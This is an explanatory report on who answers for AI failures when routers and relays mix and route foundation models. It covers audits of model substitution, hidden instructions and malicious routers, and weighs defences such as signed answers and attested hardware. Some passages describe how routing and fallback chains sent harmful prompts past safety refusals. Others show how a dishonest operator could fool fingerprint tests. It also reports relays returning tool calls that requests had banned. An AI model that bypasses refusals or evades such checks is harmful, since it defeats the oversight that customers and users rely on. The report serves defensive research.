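# Who answers for alignment failures when intermediaries mix and route foundation models

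## How a request reaches a model through an intermediary

A developer trains a foundation model, a large AI system, on very broad data, and other companies build it into many different products. Few of those companies run the model themselves. Most send text over the internet to a programming interface (an API) and get text back, and they pay by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. In the simplest arrangement, the request goes directly to the model's developer. Often now, the customer's application sends it to another company, the intermediary, which forwards the request, chooses a model for it, or combines the answers of several models.

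Companies use an intermediary because one account covers hundreds of models, a backup is ready when a model goes down, and cheap models can take the easy requests. Ramp, which sells such a service, advertises an average saving of 40%. Using an intermediary also means that more parties affect each answer. In order from the user, they are the application company, whose named product the user sees; the intermediary; the inference host, whose machines run the model; and the model developer, which trained it. The host and the developer are often different firms when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters and run them.

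OpenRouter, founded in 2023, says it is the largest business of this kind. In August 2026, when it agreed to sell itself to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Traffic has grown since. In early December, the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* processed about 147 trillion tokens in a week, a little over half of them on a single DeepSeek model. The whole service had handled 25 trillion a week in May, according to OpenRouter (2026). Spending has grown more slowly than token use, rising 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

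### Kinds of intermediary

Intermediaries differ mainly in who picks the model. A relay, such as Cloudflare's AI Gateway, forwards the request to the model the customer named, with optional filters along the way. A marketplace, such as OpenRouter's basic service, offers many developers' models. The customer still names the model, but the marketplace usually picks the company that hosts it. Moustafa (2026), who operates an AI assistant, explains in *So you want to use OpenRouter?* that a customer who asks for DeepSeek V4 Flash gets it from one of about twenty companies, most of them unfamiliar.

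A router also chooses the model for the customer. OpenRouter sells one too, called the Auto Router, and Ramp's competing product matches each request to the lowest-cost model that meets the customer's performance needs. OpenRouter warns that the Auto Router can pick a different model on every turn of a conversation, although it switches sparingly because switching costs extra. A single chat may therefore contain responses from two or three developers' models under one name.

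A fallback chain is a list of substitute models. LiteLLM, a software gateway, retries a failed request a set number of times and then passes it to another group of models. The customer wrote the list, but which model answers a given request depends on which ones are down.

In a panel, several models answer and the user receives one merged answer. OpenRouter calls its version Fusion and says that an outer model first judges whether the question needs a panel. If it does, three models by default answer in parallel, each with web search. An analyst model compares their answers and lists agreements, contradictions and gaps, and the outer model writes the final text from that list. The response names one concrete model, although at least five model calls went into it. A separate metadata record shows that the request went through Fusion. The open-source router in vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026)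 follows the same pattern, with a "judge" model in the middle.

Some intermediaries offer access to other companies' models under their own brand. Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's chat service, passes questions to Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and others, so DuckDuckGo is both application company and intermediary.

A request can also pass through more than one of these kinds of intermediary. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, sells access to them through a service called Inference Providers. That service used Hugging Face's own router until 16 November 2026 and now uses OpenRouter's (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). When an application calls a model this way, its request passes through both Hugging Face and OpenRouter before it reaches a host.

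### The dosage example, step by step

In this invented example, a company runs a health-information app and buys access to models through a router. A user asks the app how much of a medicine to take. The router sends the question to an open-weight model hosted by a third party that the app company has never dealt with. The model returns a fluent, confident answer that gives ten times the safe dose. The user takes that amount and is injured.

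Before sending the question on, the app's software adds standing instructions about tone and scope (the "system prompt"), the earlier conversation and perhaps passages from a medical database. The application company can read, change, log and filter everything sent in either direction. It may also be the only party that knows who is asking. DuckDuckGo removes personal metadata such as the user's IP address before forwarding a chat, so requests appear to the model companies to come from DuckDuckGo. This protects privacy, but a model company watching for a series of dangerous questions from one person would see all DuckDuckGo users as a single customer.

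The router then processes the question to decide which model should receive it. In OpenRouter's Auto Router, a small, fast model rates eleven aspects of the request, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether a bigger model would help. OpenRouter weighs these ratings against live prices, cached text and benchmark results, then picks a model and its level of reasoning effort within a cost tier that the customer can set. Customers can also restrict the pool with lists of allowed and excluded models. Without such a list, a dosage question could well go to a cheap model because it is short and looks easy.

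The intermediary can also alter or block a request. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to screen, edit or block any input at its sole discretion, but do not oblige it to. Customers can also turn on filters, including one for sensitive information that replaces matching text with a placeholder or rejects the request. According to OpenRouter, this filter scans only inputs, not the model's responses. Cloudflare can check both, and can block a response that contains hazardous content. A filter of that type would probably still let the dosage answer through, because a polite sentence about medicine looks the same whether the number in it is right or wrong.

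Choosing the host is a second decision, separate from choosing the model. The inputs that OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists are:

- effective price
- speed
- the wait before the first word arrives
- how often the host turns requests away for lack of capacity
- how often requests fail
- whether tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software, come back well formed.

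Software then picks a host at random, with better performers more likely to be chosen, though none of the listed measures checks whether the answers are true. If a request fails, the software sends it to one of the remaining hosts. The same question asked twice can go to different companies' machines.

This matters because hosts are not interchangeable. They run the same weights, but each chooses its own numerical precision (lower precision is cheaper but can reduce accuracy) and writes its own surrounding software. Moustafa reproduced OpenRouter's comparison of hosts for one DeepSeek model on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science knowledge, and 81% on a tool-calling test. DigitalOcean scored 75% and 58%. It is an outlier on the science test, where most hosts came within a few points of DeepSeek. GPQA doesn't test knowledge of medicine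 doses, but a host that scores 15 points lower on science questions would likely be less accurate on doses too.

The host necessarily receives the full text of each request that reaches it, and what it keeps depends on its own retention policy. By default, OpenRouter allows requests to go to hosts that may store data, but customers can restrict them to hosts that promise not to. OpenRouter says that it stores no prompts or responses itself unless the customer opts in or the content looks like child sexual abuse material.

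The developer of an open-weight model shapes its behaviour in training and publishes the weights, but can't read, log or filter requests that run on somebody else's machines. It may never hear of an injury that results. With a closed model, the developer or a cloud partner runs the system and can add filters and keep its own records.

The answer then returns by the same route. OpenRouter adds a field naming the model that answered, and a customer who asks in advance can also see which models the router considered and why it chose the one it did. The name in that field is the intermediary's claim about which model ran, and whether anyone can prove it is a separate question. The app company may keep or discard this information, and the user sees the answer under the app's name.

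### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure is an output or action that departs from what the model's developer, the customer or the user may legitimately expect. Examples include a harmful answer, a confident falsehood and an action the customer had forbidden. The tenfold dose is a failure by anyone's expectations. Three other kinds of problem look similar from the outside.

In an outage, no answer arrives, or it arrives too late. A fallback chain works around the outage by switching to another model, which may be worse at the task or more likely to guess. The customer avoids an error message but takes on a risk it can't see.

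A data leak fails the person whose text escaped, even if every answer was perfect. OpenRouter had a case in November 2026. The security firm Dragos had sent requests containing "canary" tokens, secret keys and prompts that had never appeared anywhere else, and later caught somebody trying to use them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reported no breach of the company's own systems, but the company dropped three hosts and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). It also began checking whether hosts were forwarding requests to third parties, so the chain behind a request may be longer than the intermediary knows. Rašić's *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026) concludes that customers have to vouch for particular hosts themselves and pin their requests to them. That advice would also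 apply to wrong answers, but a customer that follows it gives up part of the service it pays the intermediary for.

Deliberate misuse, where the user wants the harmful output, is harder to separate from alignment failure. If someone tricks a model into explaining how to poison a neighbour, the user is at fault, but the model has also departed from what its developer expected of it. The dosage example avoids this complication because the user asked in good faith.

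### Four senses of "answering for" a failure

To say that a company answers for the wrong dose can mean four things, and they need not fall on the same company.

Answering for a failure can mean that the company should have *prevented* it. Everyone in the example had some means of doing so. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful with doses, and the host could have run it at full precision. The router could have kept medical questions away from weak models. The app could have checked any dose against a dosage table before showing it.

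Answering for a failure can mean that the company must explain what happened, which takes records and access that few parties have enough of. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each actor in a chain of connected systems can generally see and control only the part it manages. They imagine an employee telling a workplace mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each part works roughly as its maker intended, but no one in the chain could explain everything that happened.

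A company can also answer *to a regulator*. Regulatory duties, such as testing, keeping documents and reporting incidents, depend on the role the law assigns to the company. These duties can apply before anyone gets hurt, and a breach can bring a fine even if it harms no one.

Last, it can mean *paying the victim*. The company that pays may be one that could not have prevented or explained the failure, and it may then try to recover the money from the others. The injured user in the example knows only the app company by name. The user doesn't know the host, which may hold the only evidence of how the model was running that day.

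One proposal is to divide accountability by layer. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that accountability used to centre on the developer of an application and should now follow the supply chain. Each layer would be accountable for its own contribution, and assurances would pass along the chain through documents, certificates and contracts. However, their core chain includes only frontier model developers, application developers and users, with no separate place for routers and independent hosts. The scheme also depends on being able to tell each layer's contribution apart, and Neumann and Singh doubt that this is always possible. Borrowing an image from earlier work, they compare these systems to a blended soup. When it tastes off, there may be no reliable way to find the ingredient responsible, and the fault may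 lie in the combination.

The wrong dose in the example could have several causes. The model may give the same wrong dose wherever it runs, or only this host's low-precision copy may do so. The router may have rated the medical question as trivial. A privacy filter may have replaced the patient's date of birth with a placeholder, so that the model gave an adult dose for a small child. Or the app's own instructions may have required a single number with no warnings. Each of these could put the same sentence on the user's screen. Telling them apart requires the text as it reached the model, the name of the host and its settings at the time. If the app company never turned on logging and the host deletes everything after processing, as privacy-minded customers ask it to, some of that evidence was already gone when the user felt ill.

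## Which model answered: identity and proof

Blame for the wrong dose depends on which model ran, what text it received and whether the answer changed on its way back. If the router used a cheaper model than the one it named, the developer of the named model played no part in the injury. If an intermediary put hidden instructions before the question, they may have caused a sound model to answer badly. If software between the host and the app changed the number, the model may have given the right dose.

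The app company can rarely establish any of this alone. The model name in the response is only the intermediary's claim. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, says that in current disputes "no party holds evidence" and the account given by whoever controlled the pipeline prevails.

### Difference, substitution and deceit

An outside auditor usually sees only answers, so the auditor sends the same questions to the intermediary and to the developer's own API and compares the responses. A behavioural difference larger than chance would explain can have many causes, including lower numerical precision, less computing time spent on reasoning, a hidden instruction, a shortened conversation or a different model. To show substitution, the auditor needs evidence that the answers resemble those of another known model more closely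 than those of the advertised model. Proving deceit also requires evidence that the operator knew about the mismatch and kept selling under the wrong name. Some operators buy from other intermediaries, which may have misled them too.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call it a "deceptive model claim" when a seller offers one model and the answers match another. They add that this does not establish what the operator intended, so their strongest finding is evidence of substitution.

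The right model can also give much worse answers than it should. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% when Zhang and colleagues called it through Google's own API, but about 37% through three unofficial services. One question concerned a patient in labour with major bleeding. The official API chose the correct next step in all three runs, while all three services chose the same wrong one every time. Yet identity tests at all three services matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money, though they call this a conjecture. A health app using one of these services would have answered most of these exam questions wrong, and the identity tests would not have revealed the problem.

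At two of the services, by contrast, a model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet its score on a competition mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse; another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3% on the same test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the original on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the identification was wrong, or that only some requests went to the small model.

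### What the audits found

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and do not document where they send requests. The team started from the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences and found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, it tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the identity test, and another three matched the right model but less closely than they should have.

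The team also ran the test on six endpoints of its own, where it knew which model was running. The test wrongly flagged endpoints running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. A 3% false-alarm rate would explain about one failure among 24 endpoints, not eleven. But the trial covered only three substitutions, chosen to resemble the ones the team thought it had found, so the error rate on other models could be higher.

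The people behind these services are hard to find. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. An app company that proved a service had substituted a different model might have nobody to send the claim to.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, asked ten commercial gateways 55 questions, five times each. They trained software on answers from the official APIs to recognise each model. It recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from OpenAI's own API. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. Nothing in the gateways' public documents would explain the variation. However, the software relies partly on the length and layout of answers and the number of reasoning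 steps, and a hidden instruction could change all of those without changing the model.

The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays in October 2026 that offered one or both of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the audit used 25 questions that the real model gets right and cheaper ones tend to miss, asked each five times, and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. It flagged 7 of the 10 low-price relays and 2 of the 10 others. If price made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy in their 24 endpoints. The accuracy gaps among the flagged relays also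 varied widely. One relay got 41% of the Opus questions right where the official API got 100%, while another scored 94% against 99%.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs had a flag both times, five lost theirs, two gained one and 19 never had one. Some of the changes are probably noise, since three of the five lost flags were based on small gaps, but others look real. One relay that charged the official price went from no gap on GPT-6 Astra to a gap of 25 percentage points. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This would happen if the relay sent part of its traffic to an older model. Whatever the cause, passing the first test did not guarantee that a relay would pass the second.

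The absence of a flag also doesn't prove that a relay is serving only the model it claims to. The team mixed real answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative, to see how much substitution the test could detect. The test raised a flag in only 4% of simulations when a quarter of the answers were replaced, and in 78% when half were.

#### Instructions and charges

In the same audit, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. A fixed surplus of that size could come from hidden instructions added before every question, but it could also come from false counts.

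At least one relay charged for the surplus tokens. Wu and colleagues could read account balances at six services, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens at the listed prices, to the cent, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Hidden instructions can also greatly affect accuracy. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse if it didn't know, and 20 of 40 after the team removed that instruction.

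Four relays also returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay, although the request had banned tool calls. The official APIs returned none, and neither did the relays in the second round. The test software ignored the calls, so they did no harm. In a real application, such a call would count as an alignment failure, but the records do not show whether the model violated the ban, the relay dropped the ban, or the relay added the call itself.

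#### Tampering with answers

Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup questions and found no confirmed harmful additions. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found tampering in a different part of the market. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers used cloud credentials that the team had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. According to the commentary *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, all the routers that misused credentials or took money were free.

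These results are compatible. Two of the routers in Liu and colleagues' study misbehaved only under certain conditions, which a short test can miss, and Wu and colleagues' test did not include credentials, long sessions or tool execution.

### Why the figures do not add up to one rate

The audits measure different things, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues count endpoints that fail an identity test, Wu and colleagues count relays with an accuracy gap, Lin and colleagues report shares of answers, and Liu and colleagues count routers caught tampering.

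None of the samples is random either. Zhang and colleagues found their services through academic code, much of it by authors in countries without official access. Wu and colleagues required an English website, payment by card or PayPal and a deposit of no more than $15, and they enlarged their sample after an early look at low-price relays. Most of the 428 routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The samples may also overlap, but outsiders can't check because Lin's and Wu's teams keep the names of their services private.

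The rates are even weaker evidence about established marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes OpenRouter and any other platform that discloses where it sends requests. The study of 428 routers left out enterprise services. So these audits don't show whether large marketplaces swap models.

In the one direct measurement, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) requested the same open-weight model from different hosts on OpenRouter and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and low-level software, not to a swapped model. Their result is consistent with the gaps between hosts in OpenRouter's own benchmark comparison. An auditor who treats every difference as a substitution would therefore risk falsely accusing nearly every host on a marketplace like this.

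### Logs and behavioural fingerprints

The easiest remedy is for the app company to keep its own log, which needs no one else's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to record the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version, the date and the price tier, and to keep every raw response with its timing and token counts. An app company could keep the same records, which would be good evidence of what the app sent and what it got back.

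It shows nothing beyond the first intermediary, though. In a chain of routers, the customer normally sets up only the first and can't see the rest, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out. Each intermediary would therefore have to keep records too. Wu and colleagues suggest recording the model and permissions requested, anything added to the input, the tool calls returned and the tokens billed, and keeping the model's output separate from later changes. But each intermediary writes its own log and could edit it after an accident.

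Behavioural fingerprinting lets an auditor check which model answered without relying on the operator's word. The auditor collects answers from the real model, finds patterns in them, and checks whether the intermediary's answers show the same patterns. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random numbers or short random strings. These have no right answer to memorise, and models are bad at producing randomness, so each model has its own detectable bias. The intermediary doesn't have to agree to the test, but the auditor needs access to the real model.

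The difficulty depends on how many requests the intermediary diverts. Suppose it sends a share ε of requests to a substitute, and a share q of the substitute's answers are ones the real model would almost never give. The chance that m test questions produce at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − εq)^m

To keep the risk of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs roughly ln(1/δ)/(εq) questions, where ε is the share of requests diverted and q is the share of the substitute's answers that reveal it. If the intermediary diverts 10% of requests and half of the substitute's answers reveal it, about 60 questions give a 95% chance of detection. If the substitute is a close relative of the real model, hardly any of its answers may reveal it. The auditor then has to detect a slight shift in the averages, and the number of questions needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the diverted share quadruples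 that number.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried this on 272 pairings of 17 models, using real answers from OpenRouter to simulate a dishonest gateway. When the gateway diverted 30% of requests, their 80-question test caught the substitution 85% of the time in 218 pairings, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. They excluded the other 54 pairings, many of them between models of the same family, because the models were too hard to tell apart. They also cite work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An operator that recognises the test questions could also send them to the real model.

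Fingerprinting is useful for deciding whether to keep buying from a relay. It is much less useful after an injury, because it describes many answers collected during a test, and a single harmful answer, such as a sentence about a dose, contains too little information to identify the model that wrote it. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show whether prompts are kept private, since a host can copy them and still return the expected answers.

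### Signed answers and attested hardware

A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a text. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character has changed. If the inference host signed each answer, the app company could tell whether an intermediary had altered the dose. A signature by the router would show only what the router sent, so the host or the developer has to sign the answer.

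Flores proposes a scheme in which the signature covers the exact answer, the model's name, the signer's identity and the time. Companies can also announce that they sign everything, so that customers can tell when a relay has removed a signature. Flores accepts that the host can still sign a false model name, but argues that the customer would at least have lasting evidence of who made the false claim. That would help to prove deceit, although the customer would still need another way to discover that the name was false.

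Flores's signature does not cover the request. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that ties the answer to the request, so the customer can also detect changes made to the request on its way to the model. Trusted intermediaries that alter a request or an answer would add signed receipts for what they did. This would suit a privacy filter, or a panel, since rewriting answers is part of a panel's job. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that there was no hidden prompt, that particular weights ran or that the signer was honest.

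A signing scheme can leave important content unprotected. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a system that signs requests and tool calls but not ordinary prose, token counts or the fields that identify the model. This is reasonable for a coding assistant, where the main danger is in the commands. In the dosage example, however, an intermediary could change 5 milligrams to 50 in the prose and the signature would still be valid.

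Few customers can get any of this today. Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforced such protection between the customer and the model. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to show others that OpenAI returned a given output. Some smaller hosts do sign their responses. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains that the company signs the model's name, the prompt and the output of every response. A valid signature proves only that EigenLabs put that name on that answer, though the company presents it as proof that the specific model is authentic.

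Attested hardware can give evidence about the software itself. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the exact program loaded there, and the customer's software checks that statement against a published version of the program before sending any text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a relay this way. Its trusted part has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request.

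The customer of such a relay can verify that its text went unaltered to an approved address and that the answer came back unaltered. Only the relay's operator has to cooperate, so the model developer needn't change anything. But the check only identifies the program and doesn't show that it is any good, so somebody still has to read those 851 lines. Xie and colleagues also assume that the company running the model is honest. A dishonest host could swap models behind the relay without affecting the check. Their relay only forwards text. A router that edits requests or a panel that merges answers would need a much larger program inside the enclave, which would give the customer more code to trust.

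Hosts could run the model in attested hardware. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for open-weight models to remove doubt about which model ran. It would be the most direct proof of model identity, but every host in the pool would have to adopt it.

### Which records would settle the dosage case

Each possible cause of the wrong dose needs its own record, and several companies hold them.

| What may have gone wrong | Record that would show it | Who would have to provide it |
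|---|---|---|
| The app's instructions demanded a single number with no warnings | The full request as the app sent it | Application company |
| A privacy filter removed a child's date of birth | The request before and after filtering | Router |
| The router treated a medical question as trivial | Its ratings, the models it considered and its choice | Router |
| A different model ran from the one named | Attestation of the weights loaded | Inference host |
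| Low precision or reduced reasoning spoiled the answer | The host's settings at that moment | Inference host |
| An intermediary changed the number | A signature over the answer's text | Inference host signs, application company keeps |
| The model gives this dose wherever it runs | Repeated runs of the same request on the published weights | Anyone with the exact request and the weights |

The app company should start with its own log and any routing details it asked the router to return. The log can show immediately whether the company's instructions caused the problem.

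A host that deletes everything after processing is less of an obstacle to proof if it signs its answers, because the app company can store the signature that comes back with each answer. In Guan's scheme, the signed statement contains short codes computed from the request and the answer instead of the texts themselves. The host can delete its copies, and the app company can later show that its own copies match the codes. The host's precision and other settings are harder to prove, because none of the signing schemes above requires the host to state them.

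Because the model in the example is open-weight, an investigator could also rerun the question, and would need to do so many times because the same model can give different answers to the same text. If the tenfold dose keeps appearing at full precision, the fault probably lies in the model, and the investigator would look next at its developer and whoever chose it for medical questions. If it appears only at the host's lower precision, the investigator would have more questions for the host. Wu and colleagues mention a method that compares a host's output token by token with that of a trusted copy of the model, but both have to use the same random seed, so the host would need to have recorded it. With a closed model, only the developer or its cloud partners could rerun the question, and they may have changed or retired that version by then.

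The app company will often have only its own log and a model name supplied by the router, with nothing from the host. These records show what the company asked and what came back, but not whether the model itself was bad, another model was swapped in, the host ran the model badly, or someone altered the answer. The injured user, who has only a screenshot, can prove even less. The outcome may depend on who has to prove what, and on whether a court can make the other companies hand over their records.

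## Failures that arise from combining models

Suppose the records in the dosage case survive and show no hidden substitution or tampering. Every model in the router's pool had passed the app company's tests, but the user still got ten times the safe dose. The app company might argue that it built the product from acceptable models, so the product was acceptable too.

AI agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a deliberately small example, in which a forbidden result requires two abilities and each of two agents has only one, so they can reach it only together. Checking each agent separately therefore gives no formal guarantee about the combined system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of programs, where two harmless programs can carry out a forbidden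 computation when one passes its output to the other. A monitor that could read what every agent sees would help, but the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safety checks.

These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) looked for real ones in the software around AI agents. For each set of three software updates, the team ran all eight combinations, from no updates to all three. It counted a failure only if all three together caused a safety violation while every single update and every pair stayed safe, and it found such cases on two agent test suites. A company that tested the updates only alone and in pairs would have missed them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten optional parts have 1,024 combinations. Safety engineers know this problem from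 other industries, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

When an intermediary combines models, the system can fail in four ways. One model may be faulty wherever it runs. The router may pick an unsuitable model. Someone may give a model instructions or filters that were tuned for a different one. Or a panel of models may merge answers that share an error, or add an error while merging them.

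### One faulty model in the pool

If a model gives the tenfold dose wherever it runs, the router didn't create the fault, but it affects how many users receive the wrong answer. For harmful requests, the whole system's unsafe rate is

U = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

where sᵢ is the share of harmful requests sent to model i, and uᵢ is the share of those requests that model i answers unsafely. The same sum works for dosage questions, with each model's rate of wrong doses in place of its unsafe rate.

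If two hypothetical models respond unsafely to 2% and 30% of harmful requests, a router that sends 80% of those requests to the safer model gives the system an unsafe rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. A router that sends 90% of them to the less safe model gives it a rate of 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%. Both routers could send 80% of their *total* traffic to the safer model, because harmful requests are usually a small part of the total. An app company that knows only each model's test results and share of total traffic therefore can't tell which system it has bought.

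The company also has to measure each model's unsafe rate on the kind of request that model will receive. If each model's rate were the same for every kind of harmful request, no router could do better than sending everything to the safer model. A router can do better only if the model that is less safe overall is safer on some kind of request, and the router can recognise that kind.

### How a router scores a request

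A router estimates how well each model would do on a request and weighs that against the price. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the usual aim as maximising

λQ − C

where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ sets how much quality is worth. The router has to predict quality before any model has answered. The open-source routers in their study learned to do this from 80,000 comparisons in which people voted for the better of two answers, plus 120,000 that GPT-4 judged.

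Suppose a router predicts a quality of 0.92 for an expensive model's answer to the dosage question and 0.90 for a cheap model's, at costs of 0.05 and 0.01. With λ = 1, the expensive model scores 0.87 and the cheap one 0.89, so the router sends the question to the cheap model. With λ = 3, the scores are 2.71 and 2.69, so it sends the question to the expensive one.

This sum does not include the chance of a dangerous answer. A wrong dose lowers a model's predicted quality only if the people or models judging past answers noticed such errors, which are easy to miss in a fluent answer. The votes may even favour the less safe model on harmful requests, since a person who asked for something harmful may prefer an answer that supplied it to a refusal.

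Commercial routers use other signals too. The version of OpenRouter's Auto Router launched in August 2026 sorted each prompt into one of about 30 task types and favoured the models on which customers had spent the most for that type in the past week. According to OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, the company checked this version on five benchmarks, which cover knowledge, banking tasks, search, research and coding, but not safety. OpenRouter says that the current version rates more aspects of a request, but that the customer's guardrails still only limit which models are in the pool.

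Many routers also assess each message separately. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) surveys routers that use predicted quality, delay, queue length and past performance, and none of these routers uses earlier turns. Such a router would rate "and how much at bedtime?" without using the earlier turn that identified the patient as a toddler.

#### What router tests have found

Kassem and colleagues sent 50 harmful prompts through five routers, each choosing between a stronger and a weaker model. Three open-source routers, which chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mistral-7B, sent 96%, 92% and 52% of the prompts to Mistral-7B. Amazon's router for Claude models sent 90% to the weaker model, while its router for Llama models sent 31%. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, and GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. By the formula above, the first router's unsafe rate on plainly worded prompts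 would be 96%, compared with zero if every prompt went to GPT-4o and about 50% if the router chose at random.

These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current pools. The test also used only fifty prompts, and Kassem and colleagues did not measure unsafe rates for the Claude and Llama pairs, where the weaker model may have refused too. Their finding about how the routers chose is more likely to still hold. The open-source routers sent nearly all maths and coding questions to the stronger model, even trivial ones. Adding a few words about maths or code to other queries changed the choice 98% of the time. The routers were responding mainly to the topic, and they did not treat harmful requests as a topic that needed the stronger model.

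Routers also chose badly in more recent tests, though these measured quality rather than safety. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, the router sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest tier, whose model was good enough for only half of them. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a perfect router over 15 models would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 percentage points on a mix of standard questions. A trained router captured about 9% of that gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, it chose the best overall model every time. The text of a question seems to carry little information about which of several good models will answer it correctly.

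### When a refusal counts as an error

A fallback chain, which sends a request to another model when the first returns an error, can undo a refusal. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that, by default, any error can pass the request to the next model on the customer's list, including moderation flags as well as downtime. Its example list puts MythoMax, a small open-weight model, behind Claude Sonnet. A request that one model's safety filter blocked can then get an answer from a model with no such filter. The failure comes from the fallback rule, since both models work as their makers intended.

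OpenRouter leaves this feature off until a customer turns it on, because changing the model is "a decision only you can make". That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a customer who wrote the list to keep its app running during outages may not have thought about refusals.

Anthropic offers fallback between its own models on different terms. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers it, not an outage. Customers can name up to three substitutes, each from a list of permitted targets for the original model. If they let Anthropic choose, the substitute depends on the type of risk, and some types have none, so the refusal stands. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, which documents one of its testing tools, lists only one permitted target for Claude Fable 5.

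OpenRouter accepts the same `fallbacks` setting as Anthropic but handles it with its own system, which also responds to outages and rate limits. Anthropic's list of permitted targets presumably does not apply on OpenRouter. An app company that switched between the two services could therefore change what happens after a refusal without editing the setting.

### Instructions and filters made for another model

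The dosage app's standing instructions were probably written for and tested on one model, but a router sends them to whichever model gets the question.

*AEGIS* (2025) tuned a prompt that helps GPT-4.1-mini detect malicious instructions hidden in text. The tuned prompt caught 84% of attacks on that model. Used unchanged on other models, it caught 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash, 39% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. It improved detection on all four models compared with the untuned prompt, but a company that tested it only on GPT-4.1-mini and then let a router choose GPT-4.1-nano would have far less protection than it thought.

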